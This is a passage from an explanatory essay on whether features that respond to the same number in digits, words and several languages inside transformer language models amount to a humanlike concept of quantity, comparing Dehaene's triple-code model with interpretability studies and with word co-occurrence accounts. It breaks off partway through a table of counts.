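# Whether number features shared across notations show humanlike number processing in transformers

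## Human number codes, number features in transformers, and the argument that links them

A person can meet the number seven as the digit 7, the word "seven", the Spanish "siete" or seven dots on a card. Psychologists call each of these a format, or notation. Symbolic formats use a conventional sign, while non-symbolic formats present a set of things to see or hear. A numerate adult who knows some Spanish recognizes the same number in all four, and experimenters have tried since the 1960s to work out how the mind does this. The most influential answer is that people have a code for quantity itself, in addition to one code for digits and another for words.

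The same question now arises about large language models, which learn from human text to predict the next piece of a passage. Most are transformers, networks that pass text through a long stack of layers. Researchers who record the activity inside transformers have found components that respond to the same number in several formats. Some interpret these components as a concept of quantity comparable to the human one. Others attribute them to the contexts that "7" and "seven" share in text. Number is a good test case because psychologists have measured how people process it for decades, so a claim of likeness can be checked against human data.

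### The triple-code model

The main theory of how people represent numbers is the triple-code model, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992. According to *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, he offered it as an alternative to an earlier model by the psychologist Michael McCloskey. In 1995, Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen assigned the parts of the triple-code model to regions of the brain.

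*Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) describes three codes that people use for different number tasks. The visual code holds a number as a string of digits, and people rely on it for multi-digit calculation and for telling odd from even. The verbal code holds a number as a sequence of words, and people use it to recall facts learned by rote, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one". The analog quantity code represents a number as a spread of activation on a mental number line, without digits or words. The overlap between two spreads reflects how similar the quantities are. People use this code to know that 9 is close to 10 and smaller than it.

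Translation routes connect the codes. One runs directly between digits and words, so a person can read "37" aloud without retrieving the quantity it represents. Dehaene calls this route asemantic. Another passes through the quantity code. *Number comparison in bilinguals is not affected by their second language* (Göbel, Shiron and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent extension of the theory to bilinguals, with one verbal code per language. In this version, "seven" and "siete" sit in separate but connected verbal codes, and the quantity code is independent of language.

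The argument for treating the quantity code as the meaning of a number begins with reaction times. People take longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits are closer in value, which is called the distance effect. When the distance stays the same, they take longer with larger numbers, which is called the size effect. Dehaene (2001) notes in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Numeracy* that comparing 1 with 9 is easy, 1 with 2 is harder, and 8 with 9 is harder still. The distance effect also occurs with two-digit numbers. When asked whether a number is smaller than 65, people answer more slowly for 59 than for 51, even though the tens digit alone is enough to answer in both cases.

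A third regularity, the ratio effect, combines these two. People compare numbers more slowly and less accurately as the ratio between them approaches one. This is an instance of Weber's law, which states that the smallest difference a person can reliably detect is a fixed proportion of the magnitude. Barner (2025), in *Numerical Cognition*, illustrates the effect with briefly flashed groups of objects. People find it exactly as hard to tell 50 from 30 as to tell 100 from 60, and nearly impossible to tell 35 from 30 without counting.

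A compressed number line produces this pattern. If each number *n* sits at position log *n*, the gap between *a* and *b* is log(*b*/*a*), which depends only on their ratio. With natural logarithms, 30 and 50 are 0.51 apart, as are 60 and 100, while 30 and 35 are only 0.15 apart. Single digits also fit the pattern, with gaps of 2.20 between 1 and 9, 0.69 between 1 and 2, and 0.12 between 8 and 9. Dehaene was impressed that people show the pattern with printed numerals as well as with sets of objects, since nothing about the numerals' shapes would produce it. He infers that people convert a numeral into a quantity before comparing.

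Patients with brain damage provide another kind of evidence. Dehaene and Cohen's patient Mr. Mar, who had a lesion in the inferior parietal region, could still read numbers aloud and recite simple multiplication facts, but he failed three quarters of single-digit subtractions. In one test he placed 3 midway between 4 and 8, though he had no such trouble finding the midpoint of two weekdays or two letters. A retired schoolteacher with a lesion elsewhere showed the reverse pattern, having lost the multiplication table, along with prayers and nursery rhymes, but largely kept the ability to compare numbers and do simple subtraction. Two other patients could no longer read words after strokes. When shown 44 pairs of two-digit numerals, they misread about nine in ten pairs aloud but pointed to the larger number every time. One of them read "78 76" as "seventy eight, seventy nine" and still pointed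 to 78, so the spoken words were not guiding the choice.

Electrical recordings from healthy people are consistent with this account. In Dehaene's comparison experiment, activity over the parietal region varied with the distance between the two numbers but not with whether people saw digits or words. He concluded that the region represents quantity in a notation-independent form. However, other imaging results have led some researchers to doubt that one code is used for every format, as Rączy, Czarnecka and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex*.

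### What researchers find inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Gemma 4 12B, which splits numbers into digits, so "52" is two tokens. The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma 4 12B, this vector has 3,840 entries at each token position and passes through 48 layers. The network uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

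A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in these vectors that varies with some property of the input. One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector **h** from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions:

**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

Most of the coefficients *a* are zero and none is negative. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) calls each direction **d** a feature, and its coefficient measures how active the feature is.

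Suppose one coefficient is high on "7" in "7 apples", "seven" in "seven apples" and "siete" in "siete manzanas", but close to zero on "twelve" or "dog". Its direction would be a cross-format number feature. Real examples are a little less tidy. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B under the label "the number seven". When active, it raises the scores of "7", "seven", "Seventh", the Dutch "zeven" and a form of the Russian word for seven, but "siete" is not among the ten tokens it raises most. The output tokens whose scores it raises may also differ from the input tokens that activate it.

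Similar number labels can cover different kinds of feature. On Neuronpedia, a feature from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B favours "7" most, then 8 and 6, then 9 and 5, then 4 and 3. This order is what one would expect if the feature encoded an approximate quantity, or perhaps if it only reflected which digits appear in similar contexts. A "seven" feature from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also on Neuronpedia, favours "zip", "th", "Deadly", "-league" and "-figure". These are pieces of text that follow "7" or "seven" in English, and they hardly suggest a quantity.

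A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) presents a probe that recovers numbers from token embeddings almost perfectly in several language models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

To find that out, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change part of the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Juan and colleagues ran Gemma on pairs of arithmetic problems with different answers, say 52 and 71. They then replaced a 22-dimensional part of the residual stream in one run with the corresponding part from the other. In 69 to 86 percent of swaps, depending on the condition, the language model then wrote the other problem's answer in full. Such interventions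 need controls, because any disturbance may change the output. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a suitable set. The experimenters copy activations from a format in which the language model solved a problem into a format in which it failed. They then repeat this with activations from a different problem, and once more with randomly chosen neurons.

### The argument in five steps

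The argument that joins these two bodies of research runs as follows.

1. Language models have features shared across number formats.
2. People have a format-independent quantity code.
3. The shared features and the human code do the same job.
4. So the features are a humanlike concept of quantity.
5. So training on human text produces humanlike inner processing.

The first two steps are empirical claims that researchers can test separately. The problem is step 3, which does not follow from them. Calling a code format-independent means only that it ignores format, so two such codes might have nothing else in common.

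Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025), in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, compare Dehaene's theory with McCloskey's, which they call the single semantic route model. On McCloskey's view, people convert every numeral and number word into one abstract code made of powers of ten. Both "1989" and its spelled-out form become {1}10³ {9}10² {8}10¹ {9}10⁰. Like the analog number line, this code does not depend on format. But it is exact rather than approximate, and nothing in it makes 8 and 9 harder to tell apart than 1 and 2. A feature that is active for "7", "seven" and "siete" could therefore resemble Dehaene's quantity code, McCloskey's code, or neither. Step 3 requires evidence of the quantity code in particular: the distance, size and ratio effects, and some sign that the language model uses the feature for the tasks in which people use quantity, such as comparison.

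Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested for the three effects in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They gave transformers sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9 and used the similarity between two numbers' internal vectors as a stand-in for human reaction time. The distance and ratio effects fitted almost perfectly. The size effect held across tasks in BERT, an older language model, but only in some tasks in the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math. Hu and colleagues concluded that the networks encode relations between numbers "in a human-like manner", which comes close to step 4. This conclusion depends on using similarity in place of reaction time. People are slow to compare 8 with 9, but similar vectors for 8 and 9 don't show that a network is slow to compare them.

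Step 5 is a much larger inference than the earlier steps. It generalizes from number to inner processing as a whole, and from a fact about a trained network to a claim about what caused it. A similarity between networks and people might come from the human text in the training data, but it might also come from the network's design or from the demands of arithmetic, which are the same for anything that does arithmetic.

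### Three senses of "humanlike"

Steps 4 and 5 are also ambiguous, since "humanlike" may refer to behaviour, to representation or to computation.

A language model is humanlike in behaviour if it gives the answers people give, with the same pattern of errors, which can be tested without examining its internals. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) did this by asking language models how similar pairs of numbers are. Their judgements reflected both numerical distance on a compressed scale, much as people's do, and the similarity of the numbers as strings of characters. Language models handle changes of format in a less humanlike way than step 1 might suggest. Anyone who can solve 2+5 can solve "two plus five", but the language models tested by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic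 reasoning* were nearly perfect on the digits and substantially worse on the words.

Similarity of representation concerns how the internal states for different numbers relate to one another. The states for 7 and 8 should be closer than those for 7 and 2, on a compressed scale and in every format. Hu and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, but this evidence is limited because common similarity measures compare only these relations. As Juan and colleagues observe, these measures give the same score whether two sets of states lie along the same directions or along rotated ones, and matching geometry does not establish matching function.

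To compute as people do, a system must get from the question to the answer by the same steps, and the representation must play the same part in them. A system can give the same answers and have the same representation without meeting this condition. If the triple-code model is right, even one person may answer 4 + 2 in two ways, either by completing the memorised phrase "four plus two, six" or by turning both numbers into quantities and combining those. The answer and the available quantity code are the same in both cases, but the computation differs. Psychologists learned to separate the two routes largely by studying patients who had lost one of them. Causal interventions can help separate routes in a transformer in a similar way, with the advantage that the experimenter chooses what to change.

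### Rival explanations

Several other accounts of the shared features are available, and more than one of them could be true at once.

- **Co-occurrence.** "7" and "seven" appear near the same words, so a network that tracks such regularities may give them similar vectors without having any notion of quantity; *Convergent Evolution* (2026) identifies co-occurrence in ordinary text as one source of number features.
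- **Human patterns in the text.** Dehaene reports that in all languages number words become rarer as the numbers grow, so that a network could pick up something like a compressed scale from word frequencies.
- **Translation.** The features may only match one sign to another, much as people can turn a spoken number into digits without consulting its meaning.
- **Shared output.** Two formats may look alike inside the network because both lead it to prepare the same next token.
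- **Exact digits.** The common element may be a periodic feature, one that repeats at a fixed interval such as every ten numbers, and so puts 7 with 17 when an approximate sense of magnitude would put it with 8.
- **General-purpose sharing.** Networks may form cross-format features for anything that text describes in several ways: the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, reports a feature that is active for eyes in prose, in drawings made of typed characters and in graphics code.
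- **Missing grounding.** *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to numerals an older objection by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning until something links them to the things they stand for.

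## The case that shared features are a concept of quantity

The argument for reading the shared features as a concept starts from the efficiency of a common code. A language model uses a single set of weights for digits, number words in many languages, word problems and computer code. Suppose it must pick the larger of two numbers, each written as a digit or as a word in English, Spanish or French. Without a common code, the network needs a separate method for each of the ten possible pairings of formats, whereas with one it needs four translations into the code and a single method of comparison. A fifth format then requires one more translation instead of five more methods. Training should therefore favour the common code. Since "7" and "seven" look nothing alike, the natural conclusion is that the code represents what they mean.

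Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) stated this idea most explicitly in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a language model's early layers map different kinds of input into one shared space, its middle layers compute in that space, and its last layers turn the result back into the format the context requires. The name comes from the hub-and-spoke model of the brain, which Karalyn Patterson and colleagues set out in 2007. In that model, a hub in the anterior temporal lobe integrates and stores meanings, and specialised regions such as the visual and auditory cortices are its spokes. Wu and colleagues find it "perhaps unsurprising" that brains and language models would both use a hub, because both process information with limited resources.

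Patterson's brain model is a theory of meaning in general, so a network could have the kind of hub it describes without having anything like Dehaene's number line.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The hypothesis makes a claim that researchers can measure. Let *h*(*x*) be the network's internal vector for an input *x*, and let sim be cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Then inputs with the same meaning should be closer than inputs with different meanings, whatever their format:

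sim(*h*("5+3"), *h*("five plus three")) > sim(*h*("5+3"), *h*("nine plus four"))

Wu and colleagues wrote simple sums and products in digits and in English, and compared every digit expression with every English one. In 1,123 pairs, one expression was an exact translation of the other. Another 13,293 pairs had the same value but different wording, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", and more than 1.2 million pairs had different values. Exact translations were highly similar. Pairs that shared only their value were less similar than exact translations, but more similar than pairs with different values.

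The result for exact translations is weaker evidence than it looks, as Wu and colleagues caution. The embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close before the network computes anything, so simply averaging the embeddings in each expression would also make "5+3" resemble "five plus three". The change across layers fits this explanation fairly well. After subtracting the similarity of non-matching pairs, they found that exact translations stood out in the early and middle layers, and that this advantage then fell gradually to near zero. The hub hypothesis can account for the decline, since under it the last layers are supposed to be specific to a format, but it doesn't explain why the advantage begins so early, where embeddings have the most influence. By contrast, the advantage for English and Chinese sentences was greatest in the middle layers, as the hypothesis requires.

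Wu and colleagues put more weight on the pairs with equal value, since "5+3" and "two plus six" have no number in common. But averaging the embeddings might explain this similarity too. If the embeddings of numbers lie along a line in order of size, the average of 5 and 3 is the same as the average of 2 and 6, so the two expressions will be close even if the network has not done the addition. If the line is logarithmic, the same holds for products such as 3×4 and 2×6, because log 3 + log 4 = log 2 + log 6. This explanation requires the embeddings to contain something like magnitude, so it helps the co-occurrence account only if embeddings can acquire magnitude from the contexts in which numbers appear in text.

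Wu and colleagues used a stricter control for sentences. They paired each sentence with a formal description of who did what to whom, then swapped the names in the description to change its meaning without changing its words. The correct description was still closer to the sentence than the swapped one. The same control could be applied to arithmetic using subtraction, since "eight minus three" and "three minus eight" have the same words but different values. Their arithmetic expressions, however, contained only addition and multiplication, for which order makes no difference.

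They also used the logit lens to track the network's next-token predictions across layers. This technique applies the network's final scoring step to the vector at an earlier layer, showing which tokens already score highly there. When Llama 3 was given a prefix such as "8=5+", its vectors passed through the region of English number words before reaching the digit. The scores of "three" and "3" were similar until about layer 25, after which the digit dominated.

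The triple-code model distinguishes number words from quantities, so a network that converts "5" to "five" and back may only be translating. The best reply is that the logit lens can only return tokens, so a code for quantity alone would appear as the nearest word. Evidence from other networks gives this some support. When Baichuan 2, a mainly Chinese model, processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, has no clear language in its middle layers, but translations are still similar there. The mix of languages in the training text seems to affect which language the shared hub is closest to, but not whether the hub forms.

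Wu and colleagues intervened on a language model's internal states to test whether it uses the common space, since similarity alone does not show this. They recorded the states that lead to "three" and to "two" in English sentences, then added the scaled difference between them at the plus sign of a digit equation such as "4=1+3". At the best scaling strength, the model wrote the smaller digit and then repaired the equation, giving "4=1+2+1", in over 90 percent of the 846 additions they tried. They used internal states instead of output embeddings because embeddings that already match across formats could have produced the effect alone.

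Interventions with English words also worked on other kinds of input. Intervening with "Good" and "Bad" shifted the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. Wu and colleagues also gave a vision-language model pictures of two colours and replaced its internal states for one colour with a representation of the English word for a third. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and the unchanged one more than 80 percent of the time.

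The arithmetic intervention is good evidence that a direction found in number words controls an output in digits. The repair doesn't show that the intervention changed an internal quantity, because an undisturbed network might well also add "+1" to correct the text "4=1+2". The intervention may instead have changed a shared instruction to write "two" or "2".

### Counting on in digits, words and months

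A different kind of evidence comes from identifying which parts of a network it uses to continue a sequence. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model. They gave it short texts in which successive people were born in "2", "3" and "4", or in "two", "three" and "four", or in February, March and April, and left the next item blank. They then removed components one at a time by replacing their activity with its average on scrambled sequences. They measured performance by how much higher the network scored the correct next item than the last item shown.

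Four attention heads, components that move information between token positions, mattered for all three tasks. The table shows how much performance on each task dropped when Lan and colleagues removed each head from that task's circuit. In a label such as 4.4, the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

| Head removed | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
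| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues propose that head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 carries this information to the end of the text, head 9.1 then focuses on the latest member, and a processing block in layer 9 works out the next one. Removing that block reduced performance by more than 90 percent on every task. They found heads with similar roles in the much larger Llama 2 7B. Removing the heads they had identified using number words made that model fail all 50 double-digit additions and 92 percent of subtractions, compared with about 33 and 20 percent when they removed randomly chosen heads.

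Economy predicts this, and Lan and colleagues describe the common element as an abstraction of natural number that maps both "one" and "Jan" to 1. But January is not a smaller amount than February. The three tasks, which use digits, number words and months, have order in common. A person can say what comes after "three" by reciting, which the triple-code model assigns to the verbal code. A lesion impaired the patient Mr. Mar's understanding of quantity but spared other sequences, whereas damage to the shared heads in GPT-2 Small impairs performance on months at least as much as on digits.

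De Varda and colleagues located the units used for arithmetic with digits and with number words, and found that the two sets only partly overlap.

### Features for the same number in several notations

Components can have several functions at once, so the conceptual view needs evidence about features as well. The most direct comes from Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, a study of attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "two" into "three". Working with the language model Pythia 1.4B, they proposed that the vector for such a token is the sum of two parts, one for its position and one for its kind:

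**x**("February") ≈ **v**(2) + **v**(month)

To test this, they learned to separate the parts and then recombined them across tokens. For example, combining the position part of "February" with the kind part of "one" should give the vector for "two". The recombined vector gave the right token for every held-out pair. They then tried Roman numerals, which they had not used to learn the separation. Combining the position part of "VII" with the kind part of "one" gave "seven", and the method was right for nine of the first twelve numerals. It failed on I, V and X, which are also letters. For "I", the ninth letter of the alphabet, it gave "nine".

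That error suggests that the shared part encodes place in a sequence, but two informal tests suggest that it encodes quantity. The position part of "triangle" gave 3 and that of "week" gave 7, although neither word is a member of a sequence. However, "triangle" and "three" often occur together in text, and two examples are too few to tell whether the results reflect a concept of quantity or such co-occurrence.

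Gould and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to break the vectors down further and found ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals to predict the last digit was also right for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words and months. Changing the features changed the successor head's output. When the experimenters subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits succeeded in 89 percent of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53 percent for months. They did not work for weekdays or letters.

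The network uses features that respond to the same number whether it is written as a digit or a word. These features don't fit the idea of quantity well, because they group 2 with 32 and separate 2 from 3.

Later studies found the same sharing in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that are used for base-10 addition, many of which are also used for questions about hours, months and weekdays. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered 17 of the 28 by another method, along with 14 of the 15 used for weekdays. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared equations, word problems and Python code in Llama 3 models. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the first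 format to the second corrected more than 97 percent of wrong additions and subtractions. Those neurons are in the later layers, at the position just before the answer, so they may carry a shared answer rather than a shared understanding of the numbers in the question.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about magnitude. It trained a single linear probe on Mistral 7B to predict the logarithm of a number written in either ordinary decimal or scientific notation. The probe's predictions accounted for more than 99.8 percent of the variance. A probe accounted for only about half of the variance on numerals from real scientific papers, with a median error of 19 percent. A compressed scale shared by two notations is what a quantity code would provide. However, both notations use digits, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses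 the information the probe decodes.

### Sharing across languages

If economy explains why number features are shared, other concepts that text expresses in several ways should have shared features too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing "small" with "hot" worked in the same way. The synonym edit needed about six times the natural activity, so it may not closely mimic ordinary processing.

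The researchers also counted the features active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. English was still the default, in that the shared features had stronger direct effects on English words.

That leaves open whether the shared features are merely English ones that other languages borrow. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small networks on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread:

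*H* = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

Here *p*ₗ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language *l*. The score is zero for a feature active in only one language and highest for a feature equally active in all five. In the 12-layer networks, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, whatever the mixture. The 4-layer networks showed no such rise. Middle layers can therefore share features across languages without a dominant language, though the network may need to be deep.

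Results like these strengthen the economy argument and weaken the special claim about number. A network that shares features for "small" and for opposites will presumably also share them for seven, whether or not it has a sense of quantity.

### Why separate networks might converge

A more general theory tries to explain why any capable network should arrive at the same concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns to predict enough of them must increasingly represent the things that cast them. A photograph of seven apples, "7 apples" and "siete manzanas"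 all represent the same situation, and the quantity seven is part of what they have in common.

Huh and colleagues measure convergence between two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and computing how far the two lists agree. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions. Two of the reasons Huh and colleagues offer for the convergence are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. They extend the idea to brains, which face some of the same problems.

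If networks and people converge because both model the same world, that would explain why shared number features resemble the human code, which the conceptual view otherwise leaves unexplained. It would also mean that the networks did not become humanlike by imitating human text, and that a network trained on other evidence about the same world should develop the same features.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that different families of language models converge on equivalent number embeddings, which are largely interchangeable. But these embeddings are periodic, unlike Dehaene's number line, so networks can evidently represent number as other networks do without representing it as people do. Huh and colleagues allow for such differences, noting that different senses capture different information, as touch conveys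 shape but not colour. Text gives models many exact numerals, whereas people glancing at a crowd get only a rough sense of its size.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs an account of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another if it is to claim that networks recover the structure of reality. Without such an account, a spurious correlation may pass for a representation. A more modest reading of the hypothesis says only that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. A defender of the co-occurrence account could accept this reading entirely, since networks trained on similar text will share its statistics. Juan and colleagues compared numbers in text and in images within a single network, which addresses a part of the question that cannot be settled with text alone.

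### What the view predicts

On both the conceptual view and the co-occurrence account, "7" and "seven" should have similar vectors, so finding more such shared features will not decide between them. The two views differ in what they predict for a numeral that has never appeared in text. Suppose a network learns a new sign for seven only from pictures of seven things. If the shared feature is a concept of quantity, it should respond to the new sign, and the network should immediately be able to use the sign to compare and add. If the feature depends on contexts in text, it should respond only after the sign has appeared in the contexts where "seven" appears.

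*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes an experiment with this design for grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural. The experimenters taught vision-language models new nouns, and for some of these, only images showed whether the noun was singular or plural. The mechanisms they had already located with real nouns handled these words in the same way as words learned from text. The distinction between singular and plural is very different from the one between seven and eight, but the result shows that a network can connect a word to an existing mechanism without the usual evidence from text.

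A similar prediction concerns familiar numerals. If someone rewrote the training text so that "7" and "seven" appeared near different words but still stood for the same amount, both should still share a feature that represents quantity, while a feature that reflects the surrounding words should split into separate features for each.

Interventions on a quantity feature should also have different effects from interventions on a feature made from shared contexts. Changing a quantity feature from seven to two should alter comparison, addition and estimation together in every format, including formats the experimenters did not use to find the feature. It should not affect phrases that merely contain the word "seven", such as "seven deadly sins". Changing a feature made from shared contexts should disturb those phrases too.

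Finally, a concept of quantity in Dehaene's sense must be approximate and concern amounts. Weakening it should make the network confuse 8 with 9 more than 1 with 2, a pattern we would not expect from a code for exact digits or a simple translation between signs. The same damage should spare weekdays and letters, as Mr. Mar's lesion did, whereas damage to a code for place in a sequence should impair numbers, weekdays and letters.

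## The case that co-occurrence in text explains shared features

On the opposing view, a much simpler learner that only tracks which words appear near each other could also develop shared number features. If a table of such counts can produce these features, then finding them in a transformer is not by itself evidence of a concept of number.

The idea is much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris, who noticed that synonyms like "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to occur near the same words. Linguists call this link between similar contexts and similar meanings the distributional hypothesis. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a reader who has never seen the word "ongchoi" can guess that it names a leafy green, because it appears in sentences about garlic and rice much like those about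 spinach. The reader also knows from experience what spinach is, which a table of word counts doesn't capture.

### Neighbours in common

Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two kinds of co-occurrence. Two words have first-order co-occurrence if they typically appear near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do, and second-order co-occurrence if they have similar neighbours, as "wrote" and "said" do. People seldom write "7" next to "seven", so the co-occurrence view depends mainly on second-order co-occurrence.

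To compare neighbours, researchers need a measure that doesn't simply reflect how common each word is. The usual choice is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ]

Here *P*(*w*, *c*) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of word *w* and context word *c*, while *P*(*w*) and *P*(*c*) are the shares that contain *w* and *c* respectively. PMI is zero when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often.

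Suppose a small body of text gives the following counts for two context words, "eyes" and "days". The last two columns use natural logarithms.

| Word | Count with "eyes" | Count with "days" | PMI with "eyes" | PMI with "days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| two | 60 | 20 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| seven | 20 | 60 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

There are 240 pairs. "2" appears in 40 of them and "eyes" in 120, so they would be expected to occur together 20 times by chance. They occur together 30 times, which is 1.5 times as often, so their PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41. "2" occurs with "days" 10 times, compared with 20 expected by chance, so their PMI is log 0.5, or −0.69. The word "two" is twice as common as "2", but its ratios are the same, so its PMI vector is identical. The cosine between "2" and "7" is about −0.87, so their vectors point in nearly opposite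 directions.

No digit appears beside a number word in these counts. The calculation would also give the same result for four nonsense words with the same neighbours, because it doesn't use the fact that the four signs stand for numbers. The example is simplified in the view's favour, though, since real digits and number words don't have exactly proportional counts.

### From a table of counts to embeddings

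A table for real text has a row and a column for each of tens of thousands of words. Word embeddings compress this table by factoring it, which means that each word gets a fairly short vector **w**, each context word gets another vector **c**, and the dot product **w**·**c** approximates the entry for that pair.

The small example compresses well even to one number per word. In the compressed version, "2" and "two" have the value 0.78, "7" and "seven" have −0.78, "eyes" has 0.71 and "days" has −0.71. Multiplying the values for "2" and "eyes" gives 0.55, and multiplying those for "2" and "days" gives −0.55. These products approximate the original 0.41 and −0.69 as well as one number per word can. The compression loses some detail but still gives each digit the same value as its number word.

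Many embedding methods never build such a table explicitly. Skip-gram, part of the popular word2vec software, reads through text and adjusts its vectors as it goes. It raises the dot product for each pair of words that it finds together and lowers it for *k* pairs formed at random. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these two adjustments balance:

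**w**·**c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

The method therefore factors a PMI table with a constant subtracted. The factorization is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to vary independently of the others. Vectors with fewer dimensions give an approximation that fits frequent pairs best.

Compression also connects words that are linked less directly. Suppose writers usually put "7" before "km" and "seven" before "kilometres". The two signs share few neighbours, but "km" and "kilometres" have similar neighbours. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, simulated this with artificial words. (They count the steps differently from Jurafsky and Martin, and use "first-order overlap" to mean sharing neighbours.) When words shared no neighbours but their neighbours did, their PMI vectors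 had a cosine distance of 1.0, meaning no similarity. Skip-gram and direct factoring both gave a distance of 0.0, meaning they treated the words as the same. Training pulls "km" and "kilometres" together because they predict the same words, and this can then pull "7" and "seven" together.

### Whether real embeddings put "3" beside "three"

A direct test found evidence against the strong form of this view. *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2019) tested whether published embeddings from skip-gram, GloVe and FastText placed a numeral such as "3" closer to "three" than to any other number word. Every set of embeddings did so for fewer than 2 percent of numerals. An easier test, which asked only whether "3" was closer to "three" than to "four", gave results close to chance, at 48 to 59 percent. Most versions of GloVe could place "3" closer to "three" than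 to "billion", but the other methods could not do so reliably.

Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Numeral Embedding*, got somewhat better results from skip-gram trained on Wikipedia. The correct number word was the nearest of 113 for about 7 percent of numerals, and it was nearer than the next number word for 62 percent. Both figures are above chance but far below what one would expect of synonyms.

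One likely reason is that digits and number words are used in different kinds of writing. Jurafsky and Martin make this point about "H2O" and "water", which name the same substance but would seem out of place in each other's contexts. Similarly, "7" is common in scores, dates and measurements, whereas "seven" is more common in stories.

A defender of the co-occurrence view can reply that these tests compare whole vectors, while a feature is only one direction in the vector space. The vectors for two words may be similar along that direction and differ along most others. Suppose the text now includes Spanish, with "ojos" for eyes and "días" for days. This example uses raw counts because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

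| Word | eyes | days | ojos | días | (eyes + ojos) − (days + días) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| dos | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| seven | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| siete | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | −40 |
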